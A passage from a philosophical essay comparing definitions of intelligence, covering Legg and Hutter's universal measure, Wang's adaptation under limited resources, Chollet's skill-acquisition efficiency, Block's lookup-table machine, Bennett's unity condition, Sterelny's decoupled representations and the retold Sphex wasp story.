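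This can reverse a ranking. If the generalist in the toy case earned 0.5 everywhere instead of 0.6, its total would be 0.4375, and the specialist would beat it with 0.5. But if another reference machine made the specialist's environment the most complex and gave it the weight 1/8, the specialist would drop to 0.125 while the generalist's total stayed the same. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change in this way and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents, as long as the reference machine is simple. That is plausible, since an agent that does well nearly everywhere has little to lose from a change of weights. The argument applies less well to agents with uneven abilities, which include every animal and machine we know of.

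### Adaptation under limits

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *Intelligence defined*, part of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he observes that computers already solve many problems better than people do without seeming intelligent. He asks why, if chess requires intelligence, all the other problems that computers solve don't. He finds that ordinary programs lack flexibility, versatility and originality, and he looks for the source of these qualities in how a system's behaviour relates to its experience.

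He calls a system *instinctive* if it always gives the same solution to the same problem, as ordinary computer programs and many simple animals do. An *intelligent* system can change its solution as it gains experience, and the change helps it adapt. The agent with a method for each closure in the box example would be instinctive if its maker had fixed those methods permanently, because it would always respond to the same kind of box in the same way.

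A programmer can still write a system that is intelligent in Wang's sense. The program would contain instructions for learning, and the system might learn chess, among other things. Its response to a given chess position would then depend on what it had learned before the position came up.

A system with "insufficient knowledge and resources" doesn't know enough to be sure of the right answer and lacks the time or computing power to consider everything. It has to rely on past experience, but the future may be different. Wang cites David Hume's argument that nothing guarantees that nature will go on as before. He concludes in *Intelligence as adaptation*, another part of the book, that an intelligent system "only tries to adapt", which means that it aims at success but may not achieve it.

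Flexibility can be a disadvantage. Wang expects an instinctive system to be more stable and efficient than an adaptive one in an environment that never changes or changes only in predictable ways. This is why we use ordinary software for routine calculations. An adaptive system has the advantage only where change is unpredictable but slow enough for it to keep up.

Wang explains the difference between capability and intelligence with a graph of how many problems a system can solve over time. The height of the line is the system's capability at a given moment, and its slope is how fast that capability improves. An instinctive system has a flat line, however high. Suppose one program always solves 90 problems out of 100, while another solves 10 today and 20 more each month. The first program is far more capable now, but on Wang's account only the second shows intelligence. After four months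 both would get the same score on a test, even though only one is still improving.

We seldom need to separate capability from learning in people. Babies start with similar abilities, so a child who can do more than others of the same age has usually learned faster. The original IQ relied on this by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. A computer can be capable without having learned anything, since a programmer can build in what a child would have to learn.

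The slope is an awkward measure for people who have finished learning something, such as a chess master who no longer improves and so has a flat line at chess. Fridland would still credit the master's play to intelligence because learning produced it, as she does with her own gymnastics. Wang could answer that the master would adapt if the rules changed, but that answer depends on how the master would respond to a change, which the slope at any one moment doesn't show.

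Wang also sets a stricter condition than Fridland, who accepts natural selection as the lowest level of learning. Wang counts both evolution and intelligence as adaptation, but he reserves "intelligence" for changes that experience produces in an individual, whereas evolution changes a species independently of experience.

Wang gives success a small part in intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin like his approach, but in their reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, they suggest that success at tasks should count slightly more, because this would better fit how we speak of animals and human experts. We call a surgeon intelligent partly for what she can do, without first asking how quickly she is improving.

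### The quarrel over resources

Legg and Hutter considered an earlier version of Wang's definition and rejected its reference to limited resources as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody found a way to build computers of almost unlimited power, it would be strange to deny that they were intelligent just because their resources weren't limited. Legg and Hutter add that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, not more intelligent because its brain is smaller.

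Wang says that if two systems are otherwise equal, the one that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent. This isn't quite the same as scoring intelligence per gram of brain, which the rat is a good argument against. More fundamentally, he is trying to describe the problem of acting with limited time and memory, which he thinks is what intelligence is for. A system with unlimited time and memory could consider every possibility before acting, and would never need to guess or choose what to ignore. Even someone who agrees with him that coping with these limits is the most interesting thing about minds might find it odd to deny that a machine is intelligent just because it had no need to economise.

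The two sides disagree less about data than they seem to. Legg and Hutter don't count how much computation an agent uses, but their agents have to learn from what they observe, and slow learners get less reward. In the pair of environments that reward "up" or "down", an agent that needed three failures before it switched would get only 1/8 in the second environment instead of 1/2.

### Chollet: how much a skill cost

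In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) agrees with Wang that skill is not intelligence, and tries to explain how to measure the difference. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency* over some range of tasks, and describes skill as "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". He says developers can produce skill without much intelligence by supplying either unlimited knowledge in advance or unlimited training data. Either method can produce a system that excels at a known task but can't handle a new one.

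A fair measure therefore has to account for three quantities. *Priors* are what a system has before it starts learning the task. *Experience* is what it encounters while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the situations it must handle differ from those its priors and experience cover.

Three programs might play a new card game equally well, one because its programmers wrote in the winning strategy, another after playing ten million games, and the third after playing fifty. A tournament would rank them equally, but Chollet would rate the third as much more intelligent because it became skilled with so little experience. He would rate it lower if the game were an old one with the suits renamed and the program already knew the old one.

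*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses Chollet's idea as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required. This is a rough version of his formal measure and leaves generalisation difficulty implicit, but it shows clearly how he differs from Wang. Wang's slope is improvement per unit of time, whereas Chollet measures how much skill a system gains from what it was given.

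Chollet thinks that the priors people are born with include both knowledge about the world and ways of learning, such as an expectation that things have causes. He would control for the knowledge, but he regards the ways of learning as part of intelligence. For fair comparisons between people and machines, he proposes tests that assume only the knowledge that developmental psychologists attribute to infants. This includes the persistence of objects, the difference between agents and other objects, small numbers, and basic geometry. He designed the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark this way. Tests of language or chess would be unsuitable because some people and machines have practised them.

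His definition also conflicts with Legg and Hutter's ambition to rank all agents on one scale. He argues that human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as a fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a very simple method, always going to the farthest point next. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, have more trouble in three, and are almost helpless in four. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify the range of tasks it covers, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can currently approach meaningfully.

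Legg and Hutter had themselves wondered whether humans would score very high on their scale, since much of the brain is set up for human senses, and they were prepared to accept a low score. Chollet's approach is better for comparing machines with people. A scale that gives most of its weight to very short programs may be a poor guide to whether a machine could help in a hospital. But his approach rules out some comparisons Legg and Hutter wanted to make, such as between an octopus and a robot, unless someone first decides which tasks matter for both.

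One can accept all of this as a way to measure intelligence without accepting it as a definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, because someone who thinks slowly and deeply about a single problem for years may never acquire skills unusually quickly.

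### A comparison from 2026

Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo compared these and other definitions in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), aiming to rank people and AI agents on one scale. He takes his criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition of an everyday word is more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. It should stay close to ordinary use, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. It can depart somewhat from ordinary use to meet the other criteria. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful to them. Wang had used a similar list to argue for his own definition.

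Chen applies the criteria to six definitions, which identify intelligence with IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to the environment, learning efficiently, and prediction. He classes both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's as adaptation. He also reports a survey by Monett and Lewis, published in 2018, in which 56 per cent of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of the other eight definitions.

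Chen rejects adaptation as a definition of intelligence mainly because it includes too much. Bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several host species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive extreme cold and pressure, but most people don't consider any of them very intelligent. He also objects that adaptation concerns the present environment and so neglects planning.

These objections are stronger against the word "adaptation" than against the definitions he groups under it. Wang's definition excludes evolved toughness because it requires an individual to change through experience. Legg and Hutter's measure does reward planning. In their example of a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a large one on the way down. Over the first two turns, resting earns 3/64 and climbing earns 1/4, so an agent that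 looks only one turn ahead earns less.

Grouping these definitions under one heading also hides the disagreement that matters most here. Chen himself notes that adaptation, for Wang, is more about effort than outcome, whereas Legg and Hutter count only outcomes. An agent that tries sensibly and fails everywhere would therefore count as intelligent under Wang's definition but not under Legg and Hutter's.

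Chen's case against learning efficiency has a similar weakness. He takes Chollet to assume unlimited data and computing power, and objects that AI systems would then be far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. But Chollet introduced his controls because unlimited data can produce skill without intelligence. A system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples has used a great deal of experience, so it should score lower. Chen's stronger objection is that children often learn more efficiently than adults, so intelligence would seem to decline as people grow up. Chollet could accept this, but it is far from how most people use the word "intelligence".

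Chen himself defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Two people may both foresee rain, but only the one who takes an umbrella benefits. By this definition, a weather forecasting system is not intelligent, because it predicts well but gains nothing from its predictions. The definition keeps a version of the success condition but requires success to come from foresight, which rules out lucky guesses. It does not separately require flexibility. Chen says that longer-term prediction involves revising expectations as new information arrives, but he also recognises a fast, reactive kind that works without revision, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck.

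He judges his own definition the most satisfactory, though slightly less simple than some others. The criteria leave much to judgement, and Wang weighed them differently. The comparison's individual counterexamples are more useful than its final ranking.

### A fixed method and an unfinished learner

Legg and Hutter discuss a hypothetical machine that chooses each action by looking it up in a table, which lists the best next action for every possible history of observations. The table would be far too large to build, but the example separates the definitions clearly. They accept the machine as intelligent. If a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient table.

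A lookup table doesn't fit Wang's definition of intelligence, whether it lists single problems or whole histories. If it has one entry for each problem, it always gives the same answer to the same problem, so it is instinctive no matter how many problems it covers. If it has an entry for each whole history, its answer to a problem can change as its history grows. That makes it look adaptive from the outside, but it already holds all the knowledge it will ever need. AIXI doesn't fit the definition either, because it requires unlimited computing power. Chollet would also give the table a low score, because its makers supplied everything in advance, so all its skill comes from priors. He might score AIXI higher, because it has to find out what environment it is in and starts with little more than a preference for simple explanations. That preference is arguably a way of learning rather than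 knowledge about a task.

The results are reversed for a learner that has not yet succeeded. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent gets no credit for changing its behaviour until the change brings reward. The measure counts all future reward, though, so a slow learner can still score. If an environment offers rewards of 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, an agent that takes the right action from the fourth turn onwards gets 1/8 of the total, and one that never finds it gets nothing. An agent that fails in one environment can still score well overall, because its way of learning may succeed in many others.

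Wang can already call the learner intelligent if experience guides its changes. This is harder to maintain if the changes never help, because the learner's capability would then be a flat line on his graph, like that of an instinctive system. He seems to need some improvement, at least in environments that give the system a fair chance, or any reaction to experience would count. Chollet requires more, since there is no efficiency to measure where a system has acquired no skill. But both skill and Wang's capability come in degrees. A young falcon whose dives get closer to the prey has a rising line on Wang's graph and has acquired some skill in Chollet's sense. If only a catch brings reward, however, its score in that environment is still zero on Legg and Hutter's measure.

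## The view that the inner process matters

Wang and Chollet would not call a lookup table intelligent, however good its results, because of how it produces them. Anyone who thinks flexible success is enough can reply that we don't need to look inside an agent, because what it does, and would do in other situations, shows whether it is flexible. But the same behaviour can look flexible or rigid depending on how we describe it.

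A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. We could say that it switches between two strategies or that it follows one fixed rule. AIXI, the most versatile agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, adjusts to whatever environment it is in, but it also follows one policy from start to finish. AIXI is therefore rigid if following a fixed rule makes an agent rigid, and the thermostat is flexible if doing different things in different conditions is enough for flexibility.

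The figures for the box-opening agents have this problem too. Agent C scores 2 bits for variety and 2 bits for information because we count lifting, pulling, twisting and sliding as four methods. If we count them all as one method, "using the method that fits", both figures drop to 0. Agent D opens everything with a crowbar, but if it holds the crowbar at a different angle for each closure and we count each angle as a method, it also scores 2 bits.

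Even when we name a movement, we may be assuming something about its cause. The philosopher Ned Block observes that the same motions could be a throw or, with a different mental cause, a dance to shake off ants.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks we can choose between such descriptions by studying behaviour. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he discusses Dennett's suggestion that we can treat even a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. We could then say that the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett asks what justifies such an explanation when a physical one would be more general and more exact.

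He answers that explaining behaviour by goals can reveal a pattern that a physical explanation would miss. An animal may get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, and a smell may prompt it on one occasion and a sound on another. These episodes share no physical feature that sets them apart from behaviour unrelated to food, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, and did it. According to Bennett's *unity condition*, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common.

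Bennett contrasts this with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. The behaviour gets it food, but a single link between a kind of stimulus and a kind of movement explains everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing to the explanation. The thermostat fails for the same reason. AIXI passes, because no such simple link explains its behaviour across all its environments. Heinrich's ravens also do fairly well, since hanging from the meat, stealing it and pulling up the string have little in common apart from the meat.

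Studying more behaviour can also help us identify an animal's goal. Bennett discusses an animal that snaps at flies but sometimes eats a bit of bark that the wind blows past. It might be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it might be after anything small and dark. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and ate the bark by mistake.

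A pattern is useful for explanation only if we can expect it to continue. Suppose the animal that runs and climbs for food now detects food it could get only by digging. Bennett sees two reasons to expect it to dig. Natural selection may have given it many mechanisms because they led to food, or the animal may have learned which movements get food in which circumstances. So an animal with a perfectly rigid set of inherited links could meet Bennett's condition, though he bets no such animals exist. Fridland could credit such an animal's lineage with learning, but hardly the animal itself.

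Bennett's condition deals well with the thermostat, but it doesn't make the inner process irrelevant. Whether several stimuli are of one kind depends on the animal's senses. A single receptor might make a creature respond to twenty substances that seem unrelated to us. We would then have one link where we thought we had twenty, and we might discover this only by examining the receptor.

### Many cues and many responses

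The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes two kinds of variation that both tend to be called "flexibility". Sterelny set out the theory in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), and Spurrett (2015) summarises it in *The Natural History of Desire*. The theory starts with a *detection system*, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs away from gusts of air, which it detects with hair cells on its head. Such a system needs few resources and works well where the cue is reliable, but other animals can exploit it. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and predators lure them by producing the same sequence.

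An animal can improve on a detection system in two ways. *Robust tracking* is using many cues to track one fact. To tell their own eggs from a cuckoo's, reed warblers use the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. *Response breadth* is having many responses to one fact. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on more carefully.

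Robust tracking can occur without a range of responses, and vice versa. We could fit a mousetrap with pressure sensors, cameras and infrared lasers so that it rarely mistook anything else for a mouse. It would track mice robustly, but its only response would be to snap shut. An animal might recognise eagles only by their outline, and so be fooled by a cardboard one, but have several ways of responding to an eagle.

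A person who is paralysed and can only blink has one movement, like the mousetrap, but with twenty yes-or-no answers they can convey any of 2²⁰ messages, which is more than a million. It seems right to count messages rather than movements as the person's responses, because the blinks can depend on anything that anyone asks, whereas the trap's movement depends only on whether a mouse is there.

If the paralysis were complete, the person could still be thinking but would give no responses. This is no problem for someone who regards flexible behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since a person can be intelligent without showing it. Fridland's account can also count the person as intelligent, because it includes changes in representation and processing as well as in behaviour. But nobody could detect those changes by observing the person's behaviour.

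### One state, several uses

Sterelny says that an animal with both robust tracking and response breadth has *decoupled representations*, which are internal states that track the world but are not tied to any particular behaviour. This makes them similar to beliefs. One of his examples is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert.

Papineau (2004) explains in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* how the problem of description comes up again here. The monkey may have three finer recognitions, such as "eagle far away" and "eagle about to strike", each with its own fixed response, rather than one recognition with three responses. Sterelny answers that recognising an eagle as such still has no fixed response.

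Papineau would prefer to ask whether the same information can serve different motives. Suppose a rat has learned that when a bell rings, pressing a lever brings food and pulling a chain brings water. It presses the lever when it is hungry and pulls the chain when it is thirsty, so the same sound serves two motives. A second rat has merely learned to link the bell with the lever, and it presses the lever whether or not it is hungry. Frogs seem to resemble the second rat. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape from looming threats, and damage to their visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

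This is a better test than counting responses, and experimenters can carry it out by feeding the rat before ringing the bell. A thermostat with a dial might still pass a crude version. At 62 degrees, it turns the heating on if the dial is set to 65 and off if the dial is set to 60. Papineau could reply that the reading only serves to control temperature, whereas the sight of a fruit tree can lead an animal to shade when it is hot and to food when it is hungry. But this reply works only if 60 and 65 degrees don't count as different ends.

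Philosophers also disagree about whether representation requires this kind of independence. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes "chauvinists", who speak of representation only if the response doesn't depend on one specific stimulus, and "liberals", who allow that a state tied to one stimulus can still represent the world. A liberal could say that the cockroach represents an attacker but isn't intelligent.

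### Block's machine

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if we agreed on everything an agent does, and everything it would do in situations that never arise, this would not settle whether the agent is intelligent.

Block argues against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges can be gullible, so the refined version leaves them out and defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Block writes "capacity" so that the definition includes paralysed people and people who pretend to be stupid.

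Block then describes a machine that has the capacity. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed within an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. They might model that party's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. In a version that stores less, the programmers choose a single reply for each point in the conversation, and the stored conversations form a tree.

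The tree grows extremely fast. If the questioner can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there are 1,000 possible histories after one turn, 1 million after two, and 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, after twenty. Every history needs its own stored reply, so the machine needs several billion times as many entries as there are atoms in the Earth. Block's own figure for an hour's conversation is far larger. He allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences at each of 100 places, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

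Working out answers avoids the rapid growth of a table that stores them. A table of the sums of any two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and a table for numbers below a million has a million million. Someone who can add in columns needs only three more columns to handle the larger numbers.

Block says his machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only finds a match and types what comes next. Yet it gives sensible replies and adapts them to the conversation. If someone explained a new word to it at turn three, it would use the word correctly at turn ten. It therefore meets the success and flexibility conditions as Halina words them. Fridland's version can more easily exclude it, because the conversation never changes anything in the store. The machine only moves to another branch that the programmers have already written.

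To show that we already care about how people produce their answers, Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black against one and White against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Anyone who watched only one board would think he was brilliant. When we learn that he is copying, we change our opinion of him but not of the moves.

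Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, simple retrieval from an enormous store, is not intelligent. He does not conclude that an intelligent being must think as people do. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, he argues, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

### Whether the machine could exist

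Block answers the obvious objection that no such machine could exist by saying that it only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could conceivably have that capacity without being intelligent, but he has described a machine that has it and is not intelligent. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's whole store might fit into a space the size of a human head.

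How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Fridland wants a scientific notion, and she could say that it only has to sort the creatures and machines that might actually exist. Block would accept that defence of a behavioural definition only if someone showed that the definition helped psychologists build better theories. Even if no one shows this, flexible success can be very good evidence of intelligence, even if it isn't what intelligence consists in. Nothing on Earth could store the table's 10⁶⁰ replies, so anything here that can handle all those conversations must be doing something other than looking them up.

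At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by suggesting that the point about size be built into the definition. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources required. Block objects that this definition already no longer rests on behaviour alone, because it restricts how the agent produces its replies. He also finds "averts" ambiguous. If it means preventing the explosion entirely, human beings may not count as intelligent, since our thinking may only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is enough, a cleverly reduced version of Block's machine might qualify.

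Such a machine might combine a fairly small store with tricks like those in a short program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block thinks this combination could do about as well as real people, who misread things, get bored and ramble.

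That is plausible for tricks that hide a failure to answer, but much less so for a machine that has to answer every question well, because it could save space only by using what the answers have in common. Replacing a million stored sums with the rule for addition makes a program smaller and also better at arithmetic. Block calls Dennett's amendment ad hoc, but Wang reached a similar idea for independent reasons when he defined intelligence as the ability to cope with limited knowledge and resources. Still, Block is right that anyone who accepts the amendment agrees with him that the inner process matters.

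### Whose intelligence it is

Another reply is that the machine's conversation does show intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to the programmers. On this view, the behaviour was a reliable sign of intelligence, and we were wrong only about whose it was. Block agrees that the intelligence is the programmers', since a clever pun from the machine is one that a programmer thought of.

Block holds that a machine designed to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, in reply to the objection that this argument would credit all its successes to its designers. He compares the machine to a child, who does not owe every clever remark to skilful parents. The designers of a learning machine may have no idea what it will come up with, whereas the programmers of the lookup machine wrote the pun itself.

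However, Block's case doesn't depend on the makers. In a footnote, he imagines the same machine coming into existence by a cosmic accident. It would have no programmers to credit for its answers, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent because it would still only match strings. So the reply about the makers explains where the original machine's good answers come from, but not why the machine is unintelligent.

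Bennett's theory gives a different reason to be suspicious of the accidental machine. If its first hundred replies were sensible by chance, we would have no reason to expect another sensible reply. We could expect one from the programmed machine, because its programmers chose every entry for its good sense, and Bennett mentions in passing that a creator could justify predictions as well as evolution or learning can. His unity condition may then count the programmed machine as a genuine believer, since no simple link between stimuli and movements covers its replies. The machine's reliance on a single internal mechanism, string-matching, would not change this, because the condition concerns only the links between stimuli and movements.

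Someone might still object that the fault lies in the machine's behaviour and not in its workings, since it has no information about events after it was built and can't converse for more than an hour. Block replies that a castaway could be equally ignorant of recent events, and that people can't talk forever either. If the objector answers that people *could* go on if they had unlimited memory and never got tired, that is a claim about the mechanisms in people's heads. So it seems hard to say what is wrong with the machine without mentioning how it works.

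### Testing actions in the head

Block says little about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. Dennett's Popperian creatures, one of the four types Fridland used for her levels of learning, give a more definite idea of what an intelligent process might be.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, explains that Dennett arranged the types of creature in a "Tower of Generate and Test". A Skinnerian creature has to perform an action to find out whether it works, whereas a Popperian creature can reject a bad action in its head.

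Inner testing helps only if the imagined results are a good enough guide to the real ones, as a made-up example shows. A squirrel can take four routes to a bird feeder. One works, and each of the other three ends in a fall that has a 10 per cent chance of killing the squirrel. If it tries the routes in random order without repeating any, it falls 1.5 times on average and has about a 14 per cent chance of dying. If it first imagines the routes and correctly rules out two bad ones, it falls 0.5 times on average, and the risk drops to 5 per cent. But if it wrongly rules out the good route and tries the other three first, the risk rises to about 27 per cent.

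An unintelligent mechanism must also be able to carry out the inner test. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, insists that psychologists can't explain intelligence by putting clever little people in control of the nervous system, since the little people's intelligence would then need explaining. In a reply to a critic, Dennett (2019) admits that he had skimped on how Popperian creatures could evolve from Skinnerian ones, and offers only a sketch. Halina also criticises his classification, as part of her case against a single definition of intelligence.

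Inner testing gives us a principled reason to exclude Block's machine, which never generates and compares possible replies because its programmers did that before the conversation began. But inner testing is not enough for intelligence in any broad sense. Deep Blue compared enormous numbers of possible moves before making one, but it could only play chess. Inner testing doesn't seem necessary either. A goalkeeper who dives the right way has no time to rehearse the alternatives, but Fridland would count the dive as intelligent because of the years of practice behind it.

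Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, defines intelligence in its most general form as the capacity to "extract information from the world and put it to good use". This definition doesn't require inner testing or any other particular method. The levels of the tower are then different ways of being intelligent, and the Popperian creatures' way is particularly safe.

### Ways of representing a goal

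The philosopher Silvano Zipoli Caiani makes the stronger claim that behaviour is intelligent only if we can attribute to the agent some way of representing its goal and its surroundings. *Intelligence involves intensionality* (Zipoli Caiani, 2022) starts from two conditions that closely resemble Fridland's. Intelligent behaviour is flexible, and it is purposive, meaning that it aims at a goal even if it never reaches it. Someone who flicks a light switch because they want light can be acting intelligently, but someone who leans on the switch by accident is not.

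He uses "way of representing" to mean what philosophers call a *mode of presentation*. Oedipus knew Jocasta as the Queen of Thebes but not as his mother, though she was both. He wanted to marry the Queen of Thebes and would have been horrified at the idea of marrying his mother.

Zipoli Caiani argues against Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who think that some intelligent behaviour involves no representational content, meaning nothing that could be accurate or inaccurate. On their view, as he reports it, true and false thoughts require sophisticated social practices, but simpler creatures are directed at things in a more basic way. Through a long history of dealing with their surroundings, these creatures become attuned to certain features and tend to respond to them suitably. One of their examples is early humans who made stone flakes but had no language. The toolmaker aims at a flake and adjusts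 to each stone, and Hutto and Myin think that her history with stones is enough to explain both the aim and the adjustments.

Zipoli Caiani asks us to imagine a place where every stone suitable for flaking is white and every white stone is suitable. Whether the toolmaker is collecting white stones or suitable ones, she ends up holding a stone that is both. These are still different goals, because they would lead to different choices if suitable stones came in other colours. They also have different standards of success. If she wants a stone for flaking, she succeeds because the stone is suitable, not because it is white. Her goal therefore can't be just the state in which her behaviour ends, since that state is the same in both cases.

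Zipoli Caiani makes a similar argument about flexibility. Suppose the suitable stones are later dark, and the toolmaker picks them. Myin suggests that she might be guided by a mental image that leads her to the stones most like those she used before. But the dark stones resemble the old white ones only in use, so Zipoli Caiani argues that the image can explain her choice only if it presents the old stones as suitable for flaking and not as white.

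Hutto and Myin could answer that her past dealings with stones determine what she is after. Zipoli Caiani objects that this is circular, because it explains the purpose of her present behaviour by that of her earlier behaviour. But the history need not start with purposive behaviour. It could have started with aimless handling of stones, which sometimes happened to have useful results, as in Dennett's account of Skinnerian creatures. A more difficult objection is that being white and being suitable always went together in her past, so the past alone can't show which of them mattered.

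Her present tendencies might show which goal she has. We could offer her a white stone that crumbles and a dark one that flakes well, and see which she takes. Heinrich's ravens had a similar choice between the familiar twine and a shoelace that held the meat. They nearly always chose the shoelace, which showed that they were not after twine as such. Bennett distinguishes a taste for flies from a taste for small dark things in the same way. Hutto and Myin could therefore say that the two goals differ in what the agent would do if the features didn't occur together, and that this difference doesn't require content.

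Zipoli Caiani is closer to this position than his conclusion suggests. He says he is not defending the reality of mental representations, only that we need to attribute ways of representing to an agent to pick out the patterns in what it does and would do, an approach he compares to Dennett's. If that is all he claims, two agents with the same actual and possible behaviour could hardly differ in intelligence, and his argument gives us no reason to exclude Block's machine. It supports using representational language more than it supports examining an agent's inner process.

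Sterelny's argument for representations depends more on the problems the agent faces. In the essays discussed in Metapsychology's *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, he argues that agents without internal representations do badly where single cues are unreliable or other animals try to deceive them. In his view, agents in these conditions need to track one feature through several channels, and an agent that can do this represents the feature. Hutto and Myin could accept the need for several channels but call the result a more complicated attunement.

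Their account has more trouble with creatures that try things out in their heads. Myin allows that a mental image can guide behaviour, but denies that it is accurate or inaccurate in the way a statement is. The squirrel that wrongly rules out the good route has made a mistake before it moves. The natural explanation is that it represented the route as one that would end in a fall, when it wouldn't have. Hutto and Myin would have to explain what is wrong with the squirrel's rehearsal without saying that it misrepresents the tree.

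## The view that no single definition of intelligence will do

Heinrich ruled out chance, an innate programme and learning, and concluded that his ravens had insight. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, often argue this way. Halina thinks this method depends on a mistaken picture of the animal world, which she calls the *Standard View*. It divides animals into intelligent ones, which act flexibly because they can imagine, plan and reason about causes, and unintelligent ones, which act rigidly because they rely on innate programmes or simple associations.

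Halina accepts a loose description of intelligence as flexible success. But she denies that intelligence comes from one kind of mechanism, and she doubts that anyone can make the description precise enough to fit every species.

### Intelligence by exclusion

On the Standard View, an *innate programme* is a sequence of movements that evolution has built into an animal, that a particular trigger sets off, and that learning cannot change. *Associative learning* links two events, or an action and its result, because they have occurred together. Both are thought to fail when circumstances differ from those in which evolution or training shaped them. Many researchers therefore call behaviour intelligent only after ruling out both.

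This caution has some justification, since simple mechanisms can produce impressive results, but the reasoning can also go wrong. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing automaton called the Turk. The engineer Robert Willis argued in 1821 that a person must be controlling it, because the movements of a mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform". Willis was right that a person controlled the Turk, since a chess player was hidden in its cabinet, but chess computers have since shown that his general principle was wrong.

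Halina explains the problem with exclusion by comparing it to identifying a zebra. A visitor to a zoo can use an animal's stripes to rule out a horse, but not a perfect simulation of a zebra. Our conclusions depend on which alternatives we have excluded and whether we have described them correctly. If innate programmes and associations can also produce flexible behaviour, neither ruling them out nor finding them shows whether an animal is intelligent.

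### The digger wasp

The best-known evidence that innate programmes are rigid comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside, she brought it back to the entrance and went in again alone. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

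The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to Fabre's account and found that it continues. In a second colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in another place, Fabre again found a wasp that never changed her routine. Fabre treated the adaptable wasps as a minority.

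Keijzer also traces how the exceptions dropped out of later retellings. A popular biology book from 1931 told the story of the forty trials, but added that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, had seen a wasp break the routine. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who apparently used that book, left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name when he retold the story in 1963. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and many philosophers and cognitive scientists then repeated the story as fact.

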